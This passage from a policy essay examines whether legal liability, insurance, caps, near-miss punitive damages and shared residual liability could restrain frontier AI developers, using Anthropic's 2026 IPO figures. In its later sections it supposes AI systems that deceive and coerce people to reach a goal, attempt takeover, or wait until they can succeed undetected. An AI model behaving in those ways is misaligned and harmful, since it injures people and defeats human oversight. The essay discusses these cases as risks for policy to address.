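In many cases, Bostrom would prefer to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it, because he expects safety researchers to learn most from the actual system. He also says a pause could backfire if development moves to less scrupulous companies or countries, or if computing power accumulates in the meantime and makes the eventual jump in capability more sudden. He therefore gives leaders a reason to build fast, but also a reason to stop just before deployment, when they would lose the most by stopping.

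A leader who cites AI's benefits as a reason to build has to discount them in the same way as the risk. If rivals would cause the catastrophe anyway, they would presumably find the cures anyway. If a company's departure would lower the world-level risk by only half a percentage point, it might delay a cure for cancer by only a few weeks. It is inconsistent to count all the lives that AI will save as a reason to build while counting almost none of the danger as a reason to stop. The discount doesn't apply to the company's own revenue, because competitors would get its customers if it stopped.

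### What is left of premise 3

These explanations all assume that leaders calculate, but *Making Sense of the Death Race* doubts that most of them do. It argues that game theory explanations are somewhat overdone and that many people in the field have grown used to the danger. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit odds of disaster. Inventors have also misjudged risks to themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. The essay adds that people did not cite fear of China, now a standard reason for racing, when OpenAI began. That is true, but Altman's email already made the same argument about Google.

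Habit and wishful thinking surely play some part by making leaders underrate the danger or stop feeling it. But neither explains why leaders in 2026 asked for a joint slowdown and mostly refused to slow down alone. The counterfactual discount explains that best. The race to the top also partly explains Amodei's decision to build, and the hope of longer lives helps explain why he wants powerful AI at all.

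Premise 3 is therefore true in a weaker sense than the irrelevance argument needs. The leaders do scale despite their fear, but they may have weighed their plans against only the change in risk they expected from stopping, rather than the full 20% chance of catastrophe. A leader who thinks stopping would lower the risk to 19.5% weighed a reduction of half a percentage point. One who thinks stopping would change nothing had no reduction to weigh, however frightened they are in general. And one who thinks stopping would raise the risk to 21% builds partly because of the fear.

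## Whether the feared loss exceeds any damages a company could pay

The irrelevance argument also assumes, in premise 2, that the catastrophe AI leaders fear would cause a larger loss than any damages their companies could pay. Outsiders once had to guess what a frontier developer could pay, but Anthropic's stock market filing of October 2026 replaced much of that guesswork with figures. Based on those figures, a limit of $50 billion is far too low for Anthropic.

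The claim that the feared loss exceeds any damages a company could pay can mean two things. It may mean that the harm to society would be larger than the sum victims could collect, or that the leader personally dreads the catastrophe more than the company's ruin. The first is a question about balance sheets and is easier to check, but the argument that liability is irrelevant depends on the second.

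### Cash and market value

Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Parekh's summary of the filing. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, so it had used up very little of its investors' money. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the company went public in November, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each for roughly $81 billion. The next day, Dina (2026) put the total at $119.5 billion in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, presumably because the banks took up extra shares and chip suppliers invested alongside the public.

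Adding $119.5 billion to the June cash gives about $250 billion. The actual total is probably somewhat lower, because existing stockholders planned to sell some of their own shares in the offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company receives nothing from those sales.

Most of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost in the first nine months of the year was a loss on paper. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and as the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. This accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion it lost in the first half, when its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

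If Anthropic went bankrupt, victims would have to share its money with its suppliers. The company has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing power, including about $161 billion on leases for Google's chips, and suppliers could claim compensation for the broken contracts. Suppose victims are owed $500 billion, suppliers claim $300 billion, and the two groups share $250 billion in proportion to their claims. The victims would get about $156 billion. Suppliers with a legal right to specific assets would be paid first, which could leave the victims even less.

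Anthropic's market value is several times its cash, but it is hard to say how many times. On November 10, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) reported valuations of the same offer almost $400 billion apart. Parekh describes the higher valuation as fully diluted, meaning it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued.

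The share price has also swung sharply. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Four trading days later they were below the offer price, a loss that Duprey (2026) put at nearly $500 billion in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*. On December 4 they reached a record $124.17 and had fallen to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m., according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 (2026), in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*. Across about 18 billion fully diluted shares, that fall erased about $175 billion within minutes of the market's opening, more than the cash Anthropic had held in June.

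Market value is also a poor guide to the damages a company could pay because it reflects what investors will pay for future profits, which a court can't collect in advance. The company could try to sell new shares, but few people would buy them if their money was about to go to victims. The law also normally limits shareholders' losses to the shares themselves, which protects their savings.

Victims can still get part of a company's value by taking stock in it. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, went bankrupt in 2019 after its equipment started wildfires, and it agreed to fund a $13.5 billion trust for victims, half in cash and half in its own stock. Californians still needed electricity after the fires, but an AI company whose model had just caused a disaster might have few customers left, and a government might shut the model down. The most Anthropic could pay in damages is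 therefore between $250 billion and its market value of about $2 trillion, and the worse the disaster, the closer it probably is to the lower figure.

### OpenAI and Alphabet

OpenAI hasn't yet had to publish accounts like Anthropic's because it doesn't plan to go public until 2027. It took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and had costs of $34 billion, according to a leaked financial statement that capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, treats as reported rather than official. It can't pay a large judgment out of its earnings, so it would have to use money that investors gave it to build data centers.

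Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 and ended that year with about $96 billion in cash and securities it could easily sell. That was less than Anthropic's cash in June 2026, but Alphabet could pay a $500 billion judgment with five years of profits at the 2024 rate. Anthropic would need more than sixty years to pay the same judgment at the rate its operations generated cash in early 2026, although its revenue is growing so fast that this comparison may soon be out of date.

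A company can realistically pay damages over many years if its business survives. BP has estimated the cost of its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico at about $65 billion, and it paid much of that over later years while it kept selling oil. Alphabet could probably do something similar after a disaster caused by one of its models, because it also earns money from advertising, video and cloud computing. A company that sells only AI has no such income. Alphabet could therefore end up paying far more for the same catastrophe than a smaller, equally careless developer would.

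### What insurance could add

Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned in its S-1 filing that any single insurer, and "potentially" "the insurance industry in the aggregate," might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

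EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may lack the expertise to cover AI catastrophes. They price car insurance using millions of past accidents, but they have no record of AI catastrophes. They also depend on accidents happening independently, so that most customers' premiums can pay for a few customers' losses. If thousands of businesses use the same model and it fails in the same way everywhere, their claims all arrive at once, and the insurers' own investments might fall at the same time.

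The estimated amount that insurers could cover is small compared with the losses from the catastrophes at issue. Weil put it at about $10 billion in 2024, and a December 2025 paper on regulation by insurance put it at about $20 billion. If the higher estimate is right and Anthropic bought all the available cover, the lower estimate of the damages it could pay would rise from $250 billion to $270 billion, or 8%. The same cover would increase what a startup with $100 million could pay about 200-fold. By this measure, compulsory insurance, which is often proposed as a remedy for judgment-proof companies, would increase small developers' ability to pay far more than that of the richest developer.

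Anthropic's insurance has already fallen short in a much smaller case. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors, and Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that its insurance didn't cover the whole amount. Sellers also reports that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. These could add to the claims against it after a disaster, even from businesses that never sued over the harm itself.

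### Harms of four sizes

The table compares four harms with what Anthropic could pay. The third column assumes that victims get all of Anthropic's cash and $20 billion of insurance, with nothing going to suppliers. The last column assumes that the whole company keeps its early December value of $2 trillion after the disaster, which is far too generous for the largest harms. Both columns assume that the victims win their lawsuits.

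| Harm | Size of the loss | Share collected from $270 billion | Share collected from $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large accident or cyberattack | $1 billion | 100% | 100% |
| A hijacked internet | $500 billion | 54% | 100% |
| One million deaths | $13.7 trillion | 2% | 15% |
| Human extinction | About $110 quadrillion | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic could pay for the $1 billion accident with less than half a percent of its cash. It has already agreed to pay more than $1 billion in the copyright case. For an accident of this size, premise 2 is false as a claim about money, and the law can make the company pay for all the harm it does.

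The second row is based on Amodei's scenario in which a hijacked internet costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and $500 billion is an arbitrary point in that range. If the loss were $200 billion, the company could pay all of it from cash, provided suppliers didn't claim too much. If it were $900 billion, cash and insurance would cover 30%. The result also depends on whether anyone would still buy Anthropic's models. The answer to premise 2 is least certain in this range, where a few months of good or bad business can change it.

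The value of each life in the third row comes from American regulators, who use a "value of a statistical life" to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million. A million deaths at that value come to $13.7 trillion, about fifty times what Anthropic could pay from cash and insurance.

Courts don't use the regulators' figure. In a wrongful death case, damages depend mostly on the income and support the family has lost, and on rules that vary by state. The fund that Congress set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001 paid an average of about $2 million for each death. At that rate, claims for a million deaths would total $2 trillion. Anthropic's cash and insurance would cover about 14% of this instead of 2%, but mainly because courts would count less of the harm. Other deaths, injuries and economic damage would bring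 that share back down.

The 2026 study counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, but compensating for the deaths would cost far more. Anthropic could pay for the damage in full but for only a small fraction of the deaths.

The figure for extinction is 8 billion lives multiplied by $13.7 million each, and it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. It has no practical use, because nobody would be left to bring a suit and a company of any size would pay nothing.

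As a claim about society's loss, then, premise 2 is true of extinction and of deaths in the millions, but not of harms up to roughly $250 billion, which include nearly every industrial accident in history. A few years ago the threshold would have been much lower. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $386 million, and an accident costing a few billion dollars might have bankrupted it.

### The loss as the leader feels it

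A founder doesn't feel the whole loss in the table. Someone who believes in a 10% chance of extinction may dread their own death, their children's deaths and the end of humanity, but they probably don't dread the end of humanity 8 billion times as much as a single death. The founder also doesn't feel the whole of a judgment against the company, because apart from their job, they mostly stand to lose their shares.

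Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). On the morning of December 4, they were worth about $27.5 billion. The loss of these shares can be compared with a 10% risk of the founder's own death, the low end of the range Amodei once gave for AI catastrophe.

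The value of a statistical life, $13.7 million, is a poor measure of what the founder's own life is worth to them. By that measure, a 10% risk of death is worth $1.37 million, so losing the shares would be 20,000 times worse. The founder would even choose certain death over losing a thousandth of the shares. Economists derive the figure from small risks, such as the extra pay that workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,370 to avoid one expected death among them, a statistical life is worth $13.7 million. It doesn't follow that any of them would sell their life for that amount, and the figure describes people of ordinary means.

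Jones's approach is more sensible, because it takes the founder's wealth into account. Suppose the founder spends 3% of the $27.5 billion each year, which is $825 million, or about 13,750 times the average American's spending of roughly $60,000. Let c be a person's yearly spending as a multiple of the average. How good a year of life is then depends on γ, the measure of how fast extra money loses its appeal:

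- If γ is 1, a year is worth 6 + ln(c).
- If γ is 2, a year is worth 7 − 1/c.

The constants 6 and 7 make a year of life worth six years' spending to an average American, as in Jones's paper. For a founder, losing the shares is as bad as facing a probability p of death when the value of a year without the shares equals (1 − p) times the value of a year with them. The value of p depends on how much other money the founder has.

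| Founder's spending after losing the shares | Equivalent risk of death, γ = 1 | Equivalent risk of death, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The American average | 61% | 14% |
| 10 times the average | 47% | 1.4% |
| 100 times the average | 32% | 0.14% |

If γ is 2, a founder who lost every share but could still spend ten times the average afterward would find that loss only about one-seventh as bad as a 10% risk of death. If γ is 1, losing the shares would seem nearly five times as bad as the risk. Economists haven't settled on either value, and neither is likely to be accurate for someone with $27.5 billion. Hardly anyone has had to choose between a fortune that size and a 10% chance of dying, so there is little evidence to test the formula.

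The comparison so far also understates how much the founder should fear death relative to liability, because it sets a 10% chance of dying against a certain loss of the shares, and liability is uncertain too. If a ruinous judgment is also 10% likely, the founder should fear death more in every cell of the table, since each figure is below 100%. This part of the result doesn't depend on γ. It amounts to the claim that a rich person would rather lose their money than die, which is much easier to trust than any of the percentages.

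The calculation ignores the founder's family and everyone else who would die, so it understates the fear of catastrophe. But it also treats the shares as money for personal spending. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though the filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. Each would have about $22 billion to give away at the December 4 price. A founder who expects that money to save many lives would lose more by losing it than the table suggests.

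The founders would also lose control of the company in bankruptcy. A special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, although a separate trust chooses most of the board. The share carries no right to profits, so its market value doesn't show how much they value it. Someone who believes that AI will decide humanity's future, and that less careful people would build it otherwise, might give up a great deal of money to keep that influence.

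On this second reading, premise 2 is probably true of the general fear leaders express in interviews. A 10% or 25% chance of dying with everyone they know is worse than a similar chance of losing even a very valuable company. But the premise may not be true of a decision about a particular model. Suppose a developer thinks its next model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a smaller disaster that bankrupts the company through lawsuits. For a founder who could still spend ten times the average afterward, that chance of bankruptcy is as bad as a 14-in-a-million risk of death if γ is 2, and a 470-in-a-million risk if γ is 1. Both are higher than the one-in-a-million risk that the model kills everyone, so the lawsuits are the greater personal threat.

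These odds are invented, but the pattern is plausible. For most AI systems, disasters that courts would survive are presumably more likely than extinction. So even a founder who fears AI more than any court can have more to fear from a lawsuit than from extinction when deciding whether to release this year's model.

### What a legal cap would change

Legislators sometimes limit how much a company must pay for an accident. The Price-Anderson Act, for example, limits the American nuclear industry's liability to roughly $16 billion per accident. The money comes partly from the plant's own insurance and partly from a pool that the other reactor operators pay into. Companies already can't pay for the worst catastrophes, so a similar cap for AI would matter little for some companies and some harms, but not all.

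A company pays the smallest of the loss it causes, the amount it can pay and any legal cap on its liability. The cap therefore matters only if it is below both the loss and what the company can pay. Shavell's utility company, with $100 million in assets, pays no more than $100 million for a nuclear disaster whether or not the law limits its liability to $16 billion. A $1 trillion cap would make no difference to Anthropic if it could pay only $270 billion. No cap would matter if humanity went extinct, because the company would pay nothing anyway.

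In the case of the hijacked internet, a $16 billion cap would reduce Anthropic's share of the $500 billion loss from $270 billion to $16 billion, or about 3% of the total. If the chance of such a disaster is 1%, the cap reduces the company's expected liability from $2.7 billion to $160 million. A safeguard that halves the chance would then save it $80 million instead of $1.35 billion, so a company that looked only at its own costs would refuse a $500 million safeguard that it would have bought without the cap.

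A fixed cap on liability benefits the richest developers most. A startup with $1 billion gains nothing from a $16 billion cap because bankruptcy already limits what it can pay. Anthropic would have gained little from one in 2024, when its revenue was under $400 million, but by late 2026 the same cap would have shielded most of its money. A legislature that sets a cap while an industry is young may end up protecting far more money than it intended, unless the cap rises with companies' wealth.

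Caps on the payment for each victim, by contrast, reduce what a company owes even for accidents it could easily afford. Suppose a model's failure kills 1,000 people and courts would have awarded each family $5 million. The total would be $5 billion, a small part of Anthropic's cash. A cap of $1 million per death would reduce it to $1 billion, and the families would lose $4 billion that the company could have paid.

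A cap can also change how much the founders could lose. A $270 billion payment would bankrupt Anthropic and probably make the founders' shares worthless, while a $16 billion payment would leave the company with well over $200 billion in cash and the founders still in charge. The share price might fall sharply after such a disaster, but the founders could wait for it to recover.

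## Whether liability can change a decision that fear did not

Liability adds to the fear of catastrophe, and a choice depends on the total deterrent, so liability can change a decision that fear alone did not. Premise 4 of the irrelevance argument is that a deterrent weaker than one that failed to change a decision will not change it. That would be true if the weaker deterrent replaced the stronger one.

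Expected liability can change a decision to build a model even when it is much smaller than the leader's fear of what the model might do. It only has to exceed the margin by which the expected benefit outweighs that fear. Suppose a leader expects a new model to bring in $10 billion and counts the fear as a cost of $9.5 billion. The benefit is larger by $0.5 billion, so the company builds the model. Adding an expected liability of $1 billion, about a tenth of the fear, raises the total cost to $10.5 billion, and the company doesn't build.

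The leaders' conduct shows only that B is larger than F, not by how much. Contrary to Premise 4, a frightened leader is closer to changing course than a calm one for a given benefit, so a smaller cost is enough to change the decision.

The premise is more plausible as a claim about psychology. Someone who has just spent $40,000 on a car may hardly notice another $200 for floor mats. Similarly, a leader preoccupied with extinction might find a billion-dollar lawsuit trivial. But a company's lawyers and finance staff, whose jobs usually don't include worrying about extinction, also influence its decisions.

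A large incentive can also make a small one redundant. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews the economics of accidents and concludes that liability matters less when the victims are a company's own customers, who tend to avoid products they know to be unsafe. An airline that loses passengers after every crash already has a strong reason to maintain its planes, so lawsuits may add little to the care it already takes. But the argument that liability is irrelevant concerns leaders whose larger fear has not made them careful enough, so another incentive could still have an effect.

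### Decisions smaller than whether to build

"They scale anyway" describes one very large decision. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion in early December, and no plausible expected liability would persuade its owners to close it. But the company also decides when to release a model, how long to test it and which safeguards to fit, and much less money depends on each of these choices. Liability may change them if it exceeds the cost of taking more care, just as a climber who won't give up a summit over a $50 permit may still rent an avalanche beacon for $30 if the park fines people $100 for going without one.

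Weil described such choices in his 2024 interview on AXRP, where he imagined OpenAI finding signs of misalignment in a new model before release. The company could train away the behavior it had noticed, which would be cheap but almost certainly wouldn't solve the underlying problem. It could roll the model back a little and retrain it, or roll it back further and train it on cases designed to provoke bad behavior. Or it could wait until researchers had better tools. The table gives these four options invented costs and risks, on the assumption that the company pays for a disaster even if it was careful.

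| Response | Cost of the response | Remaining chance of disaster | Total expected cost, $50 billion judgment | Total expected cost, $270 billion judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train away the behavior | $5 million | 1% | $505 million | $2.71 billion |
| Roll back and retrain | $100 million | 0.5% | $350 million | $1.45 billion |
| Roll back further, train on hard cases | $250 million | 0.3% | $400 million | $1.06 billion |
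| Wait for better tools | $2 billion | 0.1% | $2.05 billion | $2.27 billion |

A company that considered only its own costs and expected to pay nothing after a disaster would choose the $5 million fix. If it expected a $50 billion judgment, it would retrain the model. If it expected one of $270 billion, roughly what Anthropic could pay from cash and insurance, it would choose the more thorough retraining. It would wait for better tools only if it expected a judgment above $875 billion, more than Anthropic could pay. Liability therefore makes the company more cautious, but not enough to make it wait, and it keeps building in every case.

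Weil hopes liability would help the people inside these companies who already favor the slower options. They now have to appeal to their colleagues' consciences, and liability would let them appeal to profit as well. If managers are evenly split over a release date, even a modest cost could settle the argument.

Negligence law would affect how a developer tests a model much more than whether it builds one. When a driver hits a pedestrian, Weil explains, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether someone driving alone needed such a heavy car. A court would probably treat a developer the same way, asking whether it skipped a standard test but not whether it should have built the model at all. Weil wants strict liability partly because it would give the developer a reason to consider whether the model was worth the risk.

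### Why rivals matter less to liability than to fear

Liability also has an advantage over fear in a race. Nobody seems to have set out this argument in full, so this version is reconstructed from the race models and ordinary tort law. The counterfactual discount weakens a leader's fear as a reason to hold back, because a rival might cause the same disaster anyway. But a company is liable only for harm that its own model causes, and if a rival's model causes the disaster, the rival is liable. A company that holds back therefore avoids all of its own expected liability, even if it makes the world hardly any safer.

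Suppose three more months of testing would remove a flaw from a company's next model but cost $1.5 billion in lost profit. If the company releases the model now, there is a 1% chance that the flaw leads to a disaster. The company's leader would give up $500 billion of its money to prevent the disaster if it were otherwise certain. If the disaster happened, there would be an 80% chance that a court made the company pay $200 billion in damages, much less than the loss the leader fears. But the leader also expects rivals to release models with similar flaws, so the testing would reduce the world's risk by only a twentieth of that 1%.

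As a reason to wait, the fear is worth 1% × 5% × $500 billion = $250 million, which is too little to justify the delay. The expected liability is 1% × 80% × $200 billion = $1.6 billion, more than six times as much, even though the loss it is based on is smaller. Together they come to $1.85 billion, so the company does the extra testing.

| Share of the risk that rivals would create anyway | Fear as a reason to wait | Liability as a reason to wait | Decision without liability | Decision with liability |
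|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5 billion | $1.6 billion | Wait | Wait |
| 80% | $1 billion | $1.6 billion | Release | Wait |
| 95% | $250 million | $1.6 billion | Release | Wait |
| 100% | $0 | $1.6 billion | Release | Wait |
| 105% | −$250 million | $1.6 billion | Release | Release |

In the first row there is no effective competition, and fear alone is enough to make the leader wait. In the last row the leader believes that waiting would make the world more dangerous, which is close to Amodei's view of Anthropic's role. Liability almost offsets that belief in this case, but the leader still keeps building.

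A delay by one company still does little for the world if its rivals carry on. But if every developer faces the same liability, each has its own reason to do the testing, and most of the 1% risk disappears. Developers only need to trust each other to protect their own money. That could achieve part of what the leaders wanted from a joint slowdown, without an agreement.

Liability can change a developer's decision only if courts can enforce it. Weil warns that strong liability in one country might drive developers to another. A foreign developer would still be liable for injuries in the stricter country, but a court there might be unable to collect if the developer kept few assets in that country. The $1.6 billion also accounts only for disasters that people and courts survive.

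### When several companies could have caused the harm

The comparison also depends on how courts respond when a company argues that someone else would have caused the same harm. A plaintiff must normally show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Taken literally, this rule would excuse two people who each start a fire large enough to burn down the same house, since either could point to the other's fire, but courts generally hold both responsible. A driver who kills a pedestrian also cannot escape liability just because another reckless driver was a minute behind.

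Damages can be lower, however, if something else was about to kill the victim. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.*, decided in New Hampshire in 1932, a boy falling from a bridge grabbed a live electric wire and died. The court reasoned that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the power company owed nothing for the years of life he lost. An AI developer might argue the same if a rival's model had been about to kill the same people. It would need evidence about that model and those victims, and a general belief that somebody would have built something dangerous would presumably not be enough.

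Sometimes nobody can tell which defendant caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the pellet wasn't his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken, although she didn't know which one had made it, and based each maker's payment on its market share. If courts divided liability for AI harm by market share, a developer would pay partly for its rivals' carelessness, and its own precautions would save it less money.

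Several companies may also contribute to one system. Filan asked Weil about a model that one company trains, a second adapts and a third sells. Weil answered that the victim could potentially sue all three. By his account, most states let the victim collect the whole judgment from any liable company, which can then seek contributions from the others. In other states, he said, each company pays only its own share.

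Liability is harder to apply to misuse. If a terrorist used one company's model but could just as easily have used another's, the first company can argue that the attack would have happened without it. A court that accepted this argument would make the counterfactual discount part of the law. The argument is weakest for the company whose model was the first with the dangerous ability, because the terrorist had no other model to use. Liability for misuse might therefore discourage developers from being first but do little to restrain those that follow.

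### Incentives or misjudgment

In the examples so far, the leader estimates the risk correctly but lacks a sufficient reason to act on it. Filan questioned this assumption in 2024, since people in the field disagree widely about the danger. He asked Weil how anyone could tell whether most of the risk came from externalities or from "individual irrationality."

Weil called this a fair critique. He expected liability to have less effect at Meta, where Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, didn't really believe in the danger. For companies like that, Weil would rely on compulsory insurance, because the developer would have to convince an insurer that it wasn't creating too much risk.

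Filan still worried that if experts disagree this much, insurers may not know what to avoid either, and juries will struggle to set damages. Weil agreed that his plan would be hard to carry out, but thought detailed safety rules would be harder, because a regulator has to know both how large the risks are and what to do about them. Filan also worried that a lab might deploy a system that looked safe to everyone and turned out to be deadly. Weil answered that no policy short of an outright ban would prevent that.

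By the end, Filan and Weil mostly agreed about when regulation or liability makes more sense. Filan thought the case for regulation is strongest if the labs don't know what they are doing and the regulator does, and that liability may make more sense if everyone is about equally uncertain. Weil added that liability also makes sense if the labs know more than the government, and he doubted that Congress knew better than OpenAI.

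Explaining a leader's decision to keep building as a result of either externalities or irrationality leaves out the counterfactual discount, which can keep a leader from acting on a fear that is both accurate and strong. Liability should work best on that leader. It works less well on a leader who fears AI in general but is overconfident about the company's own model, and so expects very little liability from it. This mix of general fear and overconfidence is probably common.

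### Using an insurer's estimate

Weil's insurance requirement addresses this kind of overconfidence. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could deploy it only after buying enough insurance to cover that harm. The developer's costs would then depend on how risky the insurer thought the model was.

Suppose the regulator requires $10 billion of coverage. The leader thinks the chance of a claim for the full amount is one in 100,000 each year, an expected cost of $100,000. The insurer thinks the chance is one in 1,000, so it charges at least $10 million a year. If an outside safety test persuades the insurer to halve its estimate, the premium falls by $5 million, so the developer has a reason to pay up to that much for the test. Halving the risk is worth only $50,000 by the leader's own estimate.

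A premium is also harder to ignore than a remote danger. Trout notes that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and that executives who keep their jobs for only a few years have little reason to spend money preventing rare disasters. A premium bills the company this year for a disaster that might happen later. If the insurer refuses coverage, the system can't go on sale.

Trout, who works for a startup that sells AI insurance, gives several reasons why insurers may judge catastrophes better than young technology companies do. Successful insurers have learned to charge more when they are unsure of a risk. Regulators also check that insurers could survive bad years, and European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence.

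Insurers can also set conditions for coverage, not just prices. The American nuclear industry's mutual insurer covers only plants that belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects them, and the inspections affect their premiums. But the industry set up both the insurer and the institute only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators already had liability insurance from another insurer, and it did not prevent the accident.

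Lenders to polluting companies provide a partial parallel. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) examines a 2008 court decision that left some companies' creditors paying for environmental damage if the companies went bankrupt. Bond prices fell and interest margins on loans widened, which indicates that lenders took the new liability into account. Their own possible losses gave them a reason to press the companies to pollute less, whatever the companies' managers believed about pollution.

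Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout describes insurers that helped clients avoid lawsuits without making anyone safer, for example by hiring lawyers who buried damaging information after cyberattacks. Insurers struggle with dangers that nobody has thought of yet. An insurer gives a useful second opinion only if it can inspect the model and has enough at stake to do so properly.

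### Near-miss damages

Weil's near-miss damages are meant for disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. If an AI system caused a small harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a huge one, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. His example is a system that runs a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. Perhaps a few hundred of them fall ill and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but the case has revealed a system that will harm people to reach its goal, and a more capable version might have done far worse.

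Weil proposes a formula for the punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for the developer to pay for. CP is the harm to the people suing, and CT is all the payable harm that the developer should have expected from the system. EP measures how much precautions against this injury would also reduce the risk of a huge disaster, and EA is the same measure for the average payable injury. If the system could cause only one kind of payable accident, with probability q, the formula becomes S = N / q. The developer then expects to pay q × S, which equals N, the full expected harm from the disasters it couldn't pay for.

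Weil gave Filan the example of a system with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, N is $1 billion. If there is a 10% chance of a near miss, the punitive damages are $10 billion. If the patients' injuries come to $100 million, the punitive damages are 100 times as large, a ratio far above what the Supreme Court accepted in *State Farm*. Weil's example also included a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. This adds $80 billion to N and raises the punitive damages to $810 billion, three times what Anthropic could pay from cash and insurance. The company could pay in full only if the chance of a near miss were at least 30%.

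The method therefore depends on near misses being much more common than disasters. In *Noema*, Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With an insurance limit of $10 billion, that is $10 trillion, or a million deaths valued at $10 million each. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the method covers no more than $100 billion. Even if a company could pay $270 billion every time, covering extinction in full would take about 300,000 near misses per extinction.

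Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making their systems safer. Weil told Filan that this worried him. The last part of the formula partly addresses the problem by making damages high only when preventing the small accident would also have made the disaster less likely.

Weil also admitted that some disasters may come without any near miss. Filan was concerned about a system that either behaves well or does something terrible and gets away with it. Weil expected some warnings even from dangerous systems, since one might try to take over and fail, or pursue an immediate goal even if that meant getting caught. But he said other policies would be necessary if certain disasters gave no warning. As a possible backup, he suggested a proposal published in *Noema* to approve AI models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. A system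 that waits until it can succeed is among the things AI leaders fear most, and near-miss damages might do nothing to prevent it.

The legal obstacles are also considerable. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks they are unlikely to drop that requirement. Legislatures could drop it, but he says they almost never make it easier to sue. A government could also tax uninsurable risks or make other companies share the cost, so LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, goes too far in calling liability for near misses the only way to make developers bear those risks.

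### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Their shares would depend on how risky they were, judged by measures such as their computing power, the size of their models and their revenue from AI. Many American states have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers help pay the customers of one that fails.

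Suppose a model does $1 trillion of damage and its developer can pay only $270 billion. Four equally risky rivals would split the remaining $730 billion, owing $182.5 billion each. If a company thinks there is a 1% chance that one of its rivals causes such a disaster, its expected share is about $1.8 billion. It would have a financial reason to watch its rivals, share safety tools with them and press for common standards. Friedman would exempt such cooperation from antitrust law if necessary. A leader who says that careless competitors will build dangerous AI anyway would have to help pay for the damage those competitors cause.

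Sharing the cost strengthens the case for companies to hold back together, but it can also make a company less willing to hold back alone. Under ordinary liability, a delay that removes a 1% chance of paying $270 billion saves the company an expected $2.7 billion. If, as before, rivals would create 95% of that risk anyway, then under shared liability the company would still expect to pay about $1.7 billion for their disasters, so the delay would save it only about $1 billion.

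Friedman discusses a different version of moral hazard, in which a developer takes more risks because others will pay. His simplest solution is for the others to pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. But he notes that bankruptcy might destroy a company that was about to make a safety breakthrough, or put its technology in worse hands. The law could keep such a company operating and treat the others' payments as loans.

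Trout doubts that shared liability would be enough. In 1975, Congress made nuclear operators share the cost of large accidents, but they would pay only after one occurred. They created an effective body to police one another only after Three Mile Island and after they had begun paying premiums in advance.

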